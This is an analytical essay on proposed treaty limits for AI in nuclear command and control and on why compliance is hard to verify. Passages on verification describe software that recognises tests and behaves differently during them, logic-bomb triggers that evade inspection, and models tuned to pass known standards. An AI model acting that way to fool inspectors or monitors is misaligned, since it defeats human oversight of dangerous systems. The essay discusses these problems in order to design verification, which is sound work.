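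The officers who caught the false alarm of November 1979 had to look beyond the exercise data on their screens. A realistic exercise imitates everything the sensors would report in a real attack, so *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that software merging all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the exercise for an attack.

Outside nuclear command, people may already be merely approving what software produces. Saltini cites a press report that Israeli personnel served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, software designed to identify suspected members of Hamas.

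### A ban on machines that decide to launch

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) observes that when people think about AI and nuclear weapons, they usually think first of a leader handing a machine the decision to use them. A treaty could forbid this in one sentence: no computer may order or authorise the use of a nuclear weapon.

Greene (2023), in *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, published on the American law and national security website Lawfare, proposed a broader ban that would cover research and development as well as use. It would apply to fully autonomous nuclear weapons, which choose their own targets and fire without approval, and to semi-autonomous ones, such as a weapon that fires by itself after a human has set the target. Greene knew of no existing weapon of either type. He wanted the P5 to lead negotiations among the nuclear-armed states,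 with the United States, Russia and China talking first and then bringing in Britain and France.

Greene's ban on research would be hard to define, because research on a self-steering submarine may serve many purposes. Russia might also have to dismantle Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, because Greene calls it semi-autonomous, unless negotiators agreed that sensors and rules from the 1980s were not AI. The one-sentence clause would let Russia keep Perimeter as long as its crew could refuse to launch.

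Su and colleagues, writing for SIPRI, suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They would consider extending it to any autonomous vehicle able to carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, since a government could otherwise escape the ban by calling its vehicle conventional. They think this ban is a practical early goal because no such system is believed to be in operation yet. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* judges fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky, because the software had trouble identifying objects reliably, planning a route without GPS and resisting cyberattacks. The initiative would also rule out AI for automated retaliation.

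Critics say a launch ban would forbid something nobody intends to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no politician would let AI make the most important decision of their life, and that dictators would be the least willing. In its view, Biden and Xi agreed easily on human control because neither had ever considered the alternative. Nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance, so armed forces have little use for the speed that AI brings to conventional targeting. The essay also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

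The essay is persuasive about what leaders want now, but published requests are a poor guide to a secret nuclear programme. The Soviet Union built a system that could launch almost by itself, after considering a version with no crew. Greene answers that a national promise lasts only as long as the conditions that made it easy. He imagines a world in 2050 where Russia and China have adopted autonomous missiles and the Pentagon drops its own promise in response. A ban agreed while nobody wants these weapons would require governments to give up little and might prevent that. But it would do very little about today's dangers, and governments might be tempted to present it as a solution to them.

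AI Frontiers would rather limit hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. A limit would ease the pressure to decide quickly. But rockets launch these weapons, and infrared satellites can detect the launch, so countries that depend on ground radar would lose the most time.

### Human control over what the leader is told

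A broader clause would cover the information and advice leading up to a decision. Its wording comes from the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which promised that a human would take part in "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could cover early warning, intelligence assessments and the list of options given to the leader. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* contrasts the Review's wording with Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

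The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) turns this principle into more specific rules. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, wrote it with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. It came out of three years of meetings between experts from the P5 countries. Under the framework, AI could support human judgement but not replace it, and people would have to assess the software's output. If a state used probabilistic AI (software that estimates likelihoods, as machine learning does) to detect threats, its officers would need another source to compare the results with. The computers that carry launch commands would have no connection to those used for early warning and advice (an "air gap").

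Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, asks for a similar separation, which he calls a firebreak. A 2024 paper from the Arms Control Association, which Kimball directs, explains that a person would have to read the warning system's output and translate it for the command system. This air gap would prevent a software fault from passing between the systems, but a person who believed a false warning could still pass it on. The framework's requirement for another source addresses that danger, provided the source does not rely on the same model or data.

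Kimball would also forbid using AI to select targets for nuclear war plans or to choose new targets during a nuclear war, a practice planners call adaptive targeting.

Governments have not said which actions count as "critical" in this clause, and they do not agree on what a command system is. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese term refers mainly to software and applications, while the American one covers all the infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding and directing forces. Each government could therefore sign the clause and exclude whatever it had already automated.

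Supporters answer that negotiators should define the word. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the American defence think tank CNAS, calls for technical and policy criteria on how and when to keep humans in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A useful definition might list the functions covered and what the person in each must have: the original sensor data, a second source, the authority to reject the software's conclusion, and enough time to do so. Time is the hardest of these to promise, and the Future of Life Institute itself warns of misjudgement when very little time separates a warning from a launch decision.

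Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons have a different objection, that a rule about human control might make it seem acceptable for humans to use nuclear weapons. They said this privately to Su and colleagues' institute or its contacts. Negotiators could address the objection by including a sentence like one Saltini quotes from a 2024 conference document, which endorses human control "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

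### A pause on neural networks

In 2023 Saltini proposed a moratorium on neural networks in critical nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Neural networks are machine-learning models made of layers of simple connected units, including language models and most modern image-recognition software. States could keep older rule-based programs in these systems. Ideally, all nine nuclear-armed states would take part, but the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5) could begin the discussions.

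Saltini argues for the pause partly because neural networks are opaque, can be tampered with and must be trained largely on simulated attacks. She also warns that they may detect things that are not there. In her fictional example, a warning system with a perfect record mistakes a submarine drill in strange weather for a missile attack. The pause would end when states agreed on sound criteria for using the technology, or when the models became much easier to interpret and more reliable.

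Her precedent is the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests. It gave scientists time to develop computer simulations and experiments without nuclear explosions, which helped bring the United States to support a treaty banning all tests. That treaty has never entered into force, so the comparison is more encouraging about pauses than about what follows them.

Saltini expects governments to object that a pause would hold back useful technology. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024), which she co-wrote a year later, makes a better objection by arguing that excluding certain types of AI does not guarantee a lower risk of accidental war. The moratorium would allow a badly designed rule-based system but forbid a neural network that only raised doubts about alarms from older software, even though such a network might prevent a mistaken launch.

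The argument for a pause is that nobody yet knows how to tell a helpful neural network from a dangerous one in a real crisis. In his article on nuclear command, Shanahan writes that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, which treats uncertainty about a catastrophic risk as a reason for restraint, though he does not call for a moratorium. This uncertainty is a good reason to keep neural networks out of attack assessment and advice to leaders, but a much weaker reason to keep them out of cyber defence and maintenance, where engineers can test the software on real events.

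### Limits based on risk

Saltini and Pan would let each country choose its own technology as long as it kept the chance of an accidental launch below a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10 million per year. They borrowed the approach from the regulation of civilian nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark that a reactor accident should cause a large release of radiation less than once in a million years of operation. Engineers check such a target with an event tree, which starts with a fault and multiplies the chances that each safeguard will fail to stop it.

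An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation might work for a nuclear command system. Suppose warning software reports a false attack once in ten years. The other sensors fail to correct the error one time in 1,000, the officers on duty fail to catch it one time in 100, and the leader orders a launch in response one time in ten. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 gives a risk of 1 in 10 million per year, exactly the limit. If the officers come to rely on the software and miss half of the errors that reach them, the risk rises to 1 in 200,000 per year, fifty times the limit, even though humans are still involved at all the same stages. This is why Saltini and Pan say that a promise to keep humans in the loop may offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

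A limit of this kind would apply to each country separately. If all nine nuclear-armed countries were exactly at the limit of 1 in 10 million a year, the chance of at least one accidental launch in a century would be about 1 in 11,000.

Saltini's 2025 paper sets the threshold as the principle that no failure of AI should ever lead to catastrophe. Whether a system meets it depends on the model's characteristics, the system's place in or near the command chain, and how much human control and backup it has. CNAS similarly considers the role of humans, whether the AI could become a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* calls for such an assessment method for American systems.

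*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* offers the most practical test, though it intends it for governments restraining themselves and doubts that any treaty could work. It considers a use of AI less risky when:

- mistakes have minor consequences;
- companies already use something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- they can compare it with known facts;
- the rest of the system can run without it;
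- a separate safeguard can limit the damage if it fails.

Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out does well on this list, while software that guesses whether an enemy intends to attack does badly on almost every item.

Nobody can measure risks as small as a numerical limit would require. Around 80 years without an accidental nuclear launch are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a constant annual risk of almost 4%. Estimates of any lower risk would have to come from models, and Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. The safeguards in an event tree may also fail together, and multiplying their separate chances of failure would then make the system look far safer than it is.

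Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable figure too high. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control alone guarantees. Engineers can also use event trees to tell which of two designs is safer even when neither total risk estimate is reliable, so the method is more useful for engineering within each country than for setting a number in a treaty.

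### No AI attacks on the other side's command system

The clauses so far concern a state's own forces, but the Future of Life Institute's framework would also protect each state's command system from the other parties. The parties would promise not to use AI to falsify data about the status of nuclear forces or to create poisoned datasets, and not to carry out cyberattacks on NC3 or crisis communication channels. They would also avoid AI that might start a pre-emptive strike by itself because an algorithm predicts an attack.

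Su and colleagues would extend the idea to physical attacks, with steps to ensure that uncrewed vehicles never carry nuclear weapons or target nuclear infrastructure. They also suggest rules of behaviour modelled on the Incidents at Sea agreement. These could cover activities like the American, British and Australian tests of algorithms that process sonar data to track Chinese submarines.

One problem with this clause is that the same equipment is often used in conventional war. According to Su and colleagues, AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Russia had been using such bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, so Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to attack them. A treaty among the P5 would not have bound Ukraine, but a P5 government that expected a war might not want to promise to leave an enemy's radar alone.

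Proponents can reply that disabling a nuclear power's warning systems also endangers the attacker. The Future of Life Institute attributes the pressure to launch quickly to fears that an enemy will try to destroy or cripple the retaliatory force. A commander who loses warning data may assume that such an attack has begun. Negotiators could reduce the ban's conflict with conventional warfare by protecting only listed facilities with a mainly nuclear purpose, but this would leave facilities that also serve conventional forces exposed.

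The framework's wording also needs revision. It restricts AI applications "in NC3 systems" that a state uses "with the intent to cause harm" to another state's nuclear capabilities. A conventional command could argue that its software is not part of NC3, and any government could deny any intent to cause harm.

### Reports, audits and slower launches

The Arms Control Association has proposed the widest set of measures. In September 2026, Kimball called for the major nuclear-armed states to commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They would work out the safeguards in technical talks. Military officials would report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations and what they have done to reduce the risks, and independent auditors would check that they follow best practice. In his July speech, Kimball suggested that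 the reports could go to a standing group of government experts.

The Future of Life Institute asks for less intrusive checks. Each state would conduct voluntary audits of its own systems and publish its nuclear doctrine, including AI's role in it. The P5 would develop common testing standards and might eventually create an agency to recommend them. If that were politically impossible at first, the agency could begin by running joint training. The institute accepts that demanding any openness about algorithms may be "utopian", and would start by making sure a system's own operators can understand it.

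Nuclear powers would find an outside audit harder to accept than a report, because a report could describe safeguards without exposing the software. Auditors with national security clearances could keep the software secret, but a rival would have little reason to trust their conclusions.

Kimball's package also covers more than AI. He wants the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. A sole-purpose commitment would end threats to answer conventional or cyber attacks with nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review kept open a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", and that Russia widened its own conditions for nuclear use in 2024. They also find that states seem to be growing more committed to launch on warning. Negotiating AI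 limits together with these old disputes could prevent an agreement on firebreaks that governments might otherwise accept.

Slower retaliation would give a leader time to discover that a warning was mistaken, time that no rule about human control provides. The sole-purpose promise is less connected to AI, and negotiators could leave it for another treaty.

### Five cases

The table applies the clauses to five systems, on the assumption that the summary and the ranking software use neural networks. "Allowed" means only that the clause in that row would not forbid the system.

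| Clause | AI summary for a leader with six minutes | Crewed automatic retaliation system | Nuclear-armed underwater drone that navigates itself | Software that ranks strike options | Conventional AI that finds missile launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine decides to launch | Allowed | Allowed if the crew can refuse | Allowed if a person orders the attack | Allowed | Allowed |
| No autonomous nuclear weapons | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably banned | Allowed | Allowed |
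| Human control over informing and executing | Allowed if people can check the sources | Depends on what the crew knows | Depends on what it decides after launch | Allowed if people can reject or add options | Allowed unless it informs nuclear decisions |
| No neural networks in critical NC3 | Banned if briefings count as critical | Allowed if rule-based | Allowed | Banned if planning counts as critical | Allowed |
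| Risk threshold | Probably fails | Depends on the chance of a false trigger | Depends on reliability and recall | May pass in peacetime, probably fails in a crisis | Escapes unless the limit covers nearby systems |
| No AI attack on another state's NC3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed to find launchers |
| Reports, audits and slower launch | Reported, and the leader has longer | Reported | Reported if it counts as nuclear operations | Reported and audited | Probably outside the reports |

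In the first case, suppose a leader reads a language model's one-paragraph summary of forty intelligence reports, according to which an attack is probably under way. The leader cannot read all forty reports in six minutes. A state could comply with a rule that people must be able to check the sources, but the rule would not help unless other officials had already checked them. Banning the software might not help either, because tired staff would then have to write the summary in the same six minutes. Only a slower launch policy would give the leader more time.

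A retaliation system like Perimeter would comply with the launch ban because its crew could refuse to fire. But the crew would be in a bunker, cut off from the high command, with little to go on except the sensors that had activated the system. They would be in a similar position to the officer who has only the software's summary. A stricter clause might require them to have an independent way of confirming a nuclear attack. Banning the system outright might make a launch on warning more likely, since Perimeter's defenders say it allows a leader to wait.

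An underwater drone that steers itself is similar in principle to a ballistic missile, which also guides itself after launch. But a missile arrives within about half an hour, while a drone might travel for days, and the war could end before it reached its target. A ban on "autonomous" weapons would therefore need to specify which decisions a weapon may not make on its own. It could allow a drone to steer around a rock, but would not allow it to choose a new target or continue after losing contact with its commanders.

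Kimball and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* disagree about software that helps to choose targets. Kimball would ban it from war planning altogether. The article considers it less risky for choosing targets in advance than in real time, because officials can examine each recommendation before anyone acts on it. The article is more convincing about a single recommendation that staff have months to review, but Kimball has a point about whole plans. A mistake that reviewers miss could remain in a plan until a crisis, when nobody has time to look for it. A compromise would allow the software in peacetime, require people to approve each target based on the original evidence, and switch off the ranking of options once a crisis began.

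Almost no clause in the proposed treaties would restrict conventional AI that finds missile launchers, although it could threaten a country's ability to retaliate. The Future of Life Institute warns that such surveillance could expose China's mobile missiles, but its framework would not forbid it. Su and colleagues come closest, with a rule against using drones to target nuclear infrastructure, which would restrict what happened after the software found a launcher. Governments would resist going further, because few armed forces would give up software that can find hidden missiles. AI Frontiers describes how American drones loitered over Iran in 2026 to find and destroy hidden missiles before Iran could fire them. Those missiles were conventional, but software that can find them could also help to find nuclear ones.

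## Why compliance would be hard to verify

The table above depends on knowledge of how each of the five systems works, which a rival government would not have. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have "no means of verification of human control" over each other's nuclear weapons.

### What an inspector would have to find out

Missile silos are easy to check. Digging one takes months, satellites can photograph the work, and the finished silo stays where it is, so an inspector can learn whether a country has 300 silos or 350 just by counting them.

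Suppose a treaty forbids AI from assessing whether an attack is under way. Inspectors would first have to find every computer that could do this. The American nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) may comprise 250 separate systems, and satellite images can't show whether a computer inside a building runs a neural network. Even the government that owns the systems may not have a complete list of these computers. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Su, Chernavskikh and Wan expect some of the contractors and subcontractors that supply nuclear forces to adopt AI.

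The inspector would then have to find out which program each computer runs. Officials could show the inspector one version and use another. A model that recognises missiles in infrared data could fit on a memory stick and run on an ordinary office server, so the inspector may have no special machine to look for.

Even an inspector who had the right program would still have to work out what it does, and the parameters of a neural network do not show how it will behave in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that arms inspectors have always relied on physical measurements that experts can check independently. For example, inspectors measured the neutrons from a missile's warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have no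 comparable test that the whole field would accept as conclusive.

Compliance also depends on how officers use a program's output, since a careful crew can treat it as advice while a careless one lets it decide. Finally, a silo stays in place between inspections, but an engineer can replace a program in minutes after the inspectors leave and restore the old one before they return.

An inspector who was 80% sure of the answer to each of these five questions would have only a 33% chance of being right about all of them, assuming the errors were independent.

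### Enough access to catch cheating, too much to be safe

More access would reduce the doubts, but it would also show a rival how to attack the system. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this problem with one state that could secretly arm and another that watches it. The watching state needs a good enough chance of detecting a breach, or its rival will be tempted to cheat (the "transparency requirement"). But inspectors also learn other things, such as how a base is defended. If they learn too much, the watching state may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, which sets an upper limit on access (the "security requirement"). A deal is possible only if the least access one side needs is no more than the most the other can safely give.

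Suppose a government will sign a treaty only if it has at least a 30% chance per year of catching a breach. In this hypothetical example, its satellites and spies give it a 5% chance, visits to its rival's launch posts would raise that to 15%, and full access to the rival's warning software would raise it to 60%. The rival might accept the visits but refuse full access, which would reveal what its sensors miss, so there would be no deal. If the treaty instead banned something few governments wanted to do anyway, a 10% chance might be enough, and the visits would provide it.

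In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could allow enough access to make detection certain. The obstacle is that inspectors would also see other secrets.

In Coe and Vaynman's clearest example, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States was using them to organise its overthrow. American analysts knew Iraq had hidden weapons work before, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them. A nuclear power's refusal to open its command system would likewise be weak evidence of cheating, since a state keeping its promise would also refuse.

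In the model, monitoring may miss a breach but never reports one that did not happen. False reports would matter for software, though, because an inspector who found an unexplained change in a warning program could easily mistake routine maintenance for a violation.

### Which technologies governments have managed to limit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why this trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe examined how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of 24 weapons technologies, and how widely armed forces and the economy use each one. Inspectors need closer access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. The table gives an example of each combination.

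| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits, with various kinds of checking | Warships: limits, checked mostly by each country's own intelligence |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Making nuclear fuel: limits, with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons: no limits |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Of the five technologies they place there, only biological weapons are covered by an agreement, and that agreement does not provide for inspections.

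Limits on a technology can become easier to verify as its military and civilian versions grow more distinct. In the 1960s the Soviet Union launched its long-range missiles and its space rockets from the same sites, with the same boosters. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the first limits on missiles followed.

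By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with one to sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American space systems.

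This scheme does not directly cover NC3 software, because Vaynman and Volpe studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them and left out support functions such as communications. They expect most of the technologies they left out to fall in the dead zone, but add that governments have also had less reason to limit them.

NC3 software is hard to recognise. A program that merges radar tracks for air traffic control resembles one that merges them for nuclear warning. An AI treaty would also have to distinguish between two military uses. It might allow a program that checks a sensor for faults but ban one that assesses an attack, even though both could run in the same room.

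The older parts of NC3 consist of dedicated cables and consoles with few other uses. Uranium enrichment plants are similarly specialised, and many countries have opened them to inspectors. But an inspector in a nuclear command centre could learn how to stop the country from retaliating, whereas one at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's other forces. NC3's isolation therefore helps verification less than the table suggests. If the Pentagon carries out its plan to connect NC3 to the conventional command network, inspecting one would increasingly mean inspecting the other.

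Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail for these reasons and suggest regulating behaviour that others can observe. This would work for limiting how close drones fly to missile launchers, but not for banning machines that launch nuclear weapons, because the first visible breach might be a nuclear war.

### Checking the people

The missile and space rocket case suggests that a government can arrange its systems to make them easier to check. One option is to check that people still do certain jobs, without trying to prove that AI is absent. Inspectors could look at duty rosters and training manuals, interview officers, and read records of how often the crew disagreed with its software. They could also look at how long each decision took, since an officer who confirms every warning within two seconds is not checking them.

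This would show that a government employs people for the job and has told them to use their own judgment. But managers can write the records afterwards, and officers can rehearse their answers.

An exercise would provide better evidence. The hosts could mix false warnings into a simulated crisis while foreign observers counted how many the crew rejected. If the crew rejected all 30 false warnings, the observers could be 95% confident that it would mistake fewer than about one in ten for real under the same conditions. To lower that to one in a hundred, the crew would have to reject about 300 in a row. The hosts would have good reason to refuse such an exercise, because the observers would also learn which false warnings came closest to fooling the crew.

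The results of an observed exercise could mislead because the hosts would choose the crew, and the crew would know that foreigners were watching. People may also trust software less in an exercise than after years of working with it. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise on nuclear decisions, described in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), in which players had more confidence in human advisers than in AI ones. The researchers suggest that this distrust may fade as AI becomes more familiar.

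### Demonstrations and cables

The hosts could also demonstrate the software, for instance by simulating an attack in which nobody approves a launch and showing that no order goes out. This would prove that the version on display waits for a person's approval.

A test showing that one version of an AI system complies with a treaty would not prove that the version in service does. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test. A government has more money and more reason to deceive than a carmaker. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares the danger to a logic bomb, malicious code that does nothing unusual until a particular trigger activates it. An inspector who did not know the trigger could run thousands of tests without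 activating the code.

A physical link that needs a person is harder to fake. It could be an air gap between warning and command computers, as some proposals suggest, or a break in a launch circuit that only a hand-turned key can close. Inspectors could follow the cables, confirm that no wire crosses the gap, and put numbered seals on the panels, all without seeing the software.

An inspection would prove only that no signal passes through the inspected equipment. There might be a second route, such as a radio link or a cable under the floor. Malicious code can also reach control systems that have no internet connection, as Stuxnet did when it damaged Iranian centrifuges in 2010.

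Even so, physical links are probably the best of these methods for checking a ban on machine launch. Removing one means breaking seals and pulling wires at many sites, which takes longer than changing a program and involves more people who might reveal it. The best time to install them is while a country is rebuilding its command system. Wehsener and colleagues note that many older American systems are analogue and expect their replacements to rely mainly on software. A gap that old equipment provides today may therefore disappear unless someone decides to keep it.

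### Fingerprints for secret software

Cryptography offers a way to check a program without reading it. An engineer runs the program through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter of the program produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the program. A government could give its rival the string for its warning software and keep the software secret. If a false alarm later caused a crisis, an investigator whom both sides accepted could examine the program, recalculate the string and confirm that it was the one the government had declared.

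Such a commitment would make it harder to falsify the record after an accident, but it would not reveal what the program does or prove that the warning centre uses it. The rival would also need a new string after each update, and the dates would show how often engineers were changing the system. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that even narrow reports of this kind can reveal an AI laboratory's schedule when an analyst combines them with satellite pictures and purchase records.

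Proving that a computer is running the declared program requires trusting a piece of hardware inside it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest how rivals might build such hardware for AI chips. Each side would design its own security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Nested protective cases, each made by a different side, would reveal tampering.

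These designs are for data centres. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls their use in military systems such as drones more speculative, partly because it is hard to prove that the trusted chip is part of the system. A nuclear power would also have to put hardware that its enemy helped design into the system it would use to retaliate against that enemy, and generals seem very unlikely to agree to this.

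A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a hash by letting a government prove that a secret program has a certain property without revealing anything else about the program. But the property has to be stated in exact mathematical terms. A government might be able to prove that a program never sends a launch order without an officer's digital signature, but not that the officer had a real chance to disagree. Daley adds that no such proof can settle how much remaining risk a government should accept or who should judge unclear evidence.

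### Tests that both sides accept

Shared testing standards would give both sides the same definition of compliance, though they would not show whether either side was complying. A standard could specify how many simulated attacks a warning model must be tested against, what share of false alarms is acceptable and what counts as an independent second source. Without one, a government's report that its software had "passed testing" would be almost meaningless.

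Officials would need help to write a standard. Wehsener and colleagues found that policymakers knew too little about AI to identify ways of evaluating it. Daley would model joint technical work on the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Governments then used its ideas in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI changes too fast for such a long project, so he wants short rounds of testing that experts can revise.

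Perry World House is less worried about the pace of change because armed forces take years, not months, to absorb new technology. This argument is more convincing for nuclear command, where a system may stay in service for decades, than for the commercial models that intelligence analysts already use.

Standards could be misleading, because engineers who know the test can tune a model to pass it. A government would also normally test its own software and report the results itself.

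### Auditors, informants and spies

A country would let only its own auditors, and no other outsiders, see everything. According to Su and colleagues, China proposed in 2021 that every state set up a mechanism to hold people accountable for military AI. A national audit could find software that the nuclear command did not know it was using, which would make everyone safer even if the results stayed secret.

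A rival has more reason to believe an audit that embarrasses the government. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, told the Pentagon to develop a framework for guiding investment in its joint command network and measuring progress. A government trying to impress its enemies would be unlikely to publish such a recommendation. But a system's most sensitive faults would stay classified, and countries without an independent legislature or press have no equivalent audits. Audits would therefore reveal more about American systems than about Chinese ones.

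Informants can reveal what governments hide from auditors. A Soviet officer did this when he described Perimeter, though he spoke openly only after the Cold War. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on civilian AI, includes protection for whistleblowers, but people who disclose nuclear secrets can face long prison terms. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A treaty could require governments to let staff report breaches to an international body, but few staff would trust their government to keep that promise.

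Intelligence agencies would look for breaches whether or not a treaty mentioned such spying. They might intercept messages during an exercise, notice that a warning centre had cut its night shift, or recruit an engineer. Finding no evidence of a breach would prove little, as it did in Iraq. The most direct method would be to hack into the rival's command system and read the software, but a country would also do this to prepare to disable the system before an attack. If the rival found the intruder, it could not tell whether the purpose was to check compliance or to prepare for an attack.

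AI will make intelligence work more effective, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that this can make compliance harder to verify. When the same information reveals both compliance and military weaknesses, better tools make each inspection more dangerous for the inspected country, so it may allow fewer inspections.

### What tracking AI chips can contribute

Most of the recent technical research on verifying AI agreements deals with the largest civilian models. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), software is so hard to check that many proposals would instead track the advanced chips that run it, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, in buildings that use a lot of electricity.

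*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed scheme, which has six layers: security features built into the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues believe that each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The technical layers still need a lot of research, and some of the equipment does not exist yet.

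The scheme covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes, and recognising a missile launch is a narrow purpose. A model that briefs a national leader would need broader abilities, but once trained, it may run on a single server with eight advanced chips.

Eight chips could easily escape notice. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, sensors that measured power use to within 1% could miss 100 of them. Aarne and Petrie suggest closely examining one in every 1,000 finished chips for tampering. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of catching at least one altered chip if a cheat had altered 1,000, but only a 0.8% chance if the cheat had altered eight.

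The comparison with plutonium fails for the same reason. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes a country might make a bomb from eight kilograms of plutonium, and designs its inspections to detect the loss of that much. A forbidden warning model has no minimum size that would be useful to inspectors.

Checks that rely on people also weaken as projects shrink, because fewer people know the secret. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering would be unreliable for checking small deployments. They see more promise in chip security features and cable taps, which might show that a particular advanced model never leaves approved data centres.

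If this last idea worked, the United States and China could each prove that its newest civilian models were not running in its nuclear command systems. The proof would not cover models trained by the armed forces or models that anyone can download.

### How much doubt a government will accept

Even if governments agreed on all the technical facts, they would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors were necessary because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley explains that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was tolerable, not the results of a calculation. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they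 signed that summer allowed underground testing to continue.

Negotiators on AI might similarly ban uncrewed nuclear bombers and require keys at launch posts, because inspectors can check these, but leave out the warning software that worries most experts.

Daley also describes how doubt about compliance can grow. A government that fears espionage restricts inspections, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country then demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of espionage. He advises designing checks so that the inspected country can see exactly what information leaves the building, though he concedes that some information will always leak.

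Better verification methods will not help if neither government wants a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to an agreement in principle before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it, and that they do not seem open to one today.

### What an unverified promise is worth

A sceptic may ask why a government should seek a promise that nobody can check, since a cheat would sign it too. An open society would probably keep its promise, because journalists and legislators might expose a breach, while a closed one could break it freely. Officials might also stop working on other protections because they believed the treaty had solved the problem. The Soviet biological weapons programme and the promises to retarget missiles are good precedents for the sceptic's argument. The Future of Life Institute wants joint declarations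 from the P5 as the basis for a wider agreement, but it adds that "declarations are not enough".

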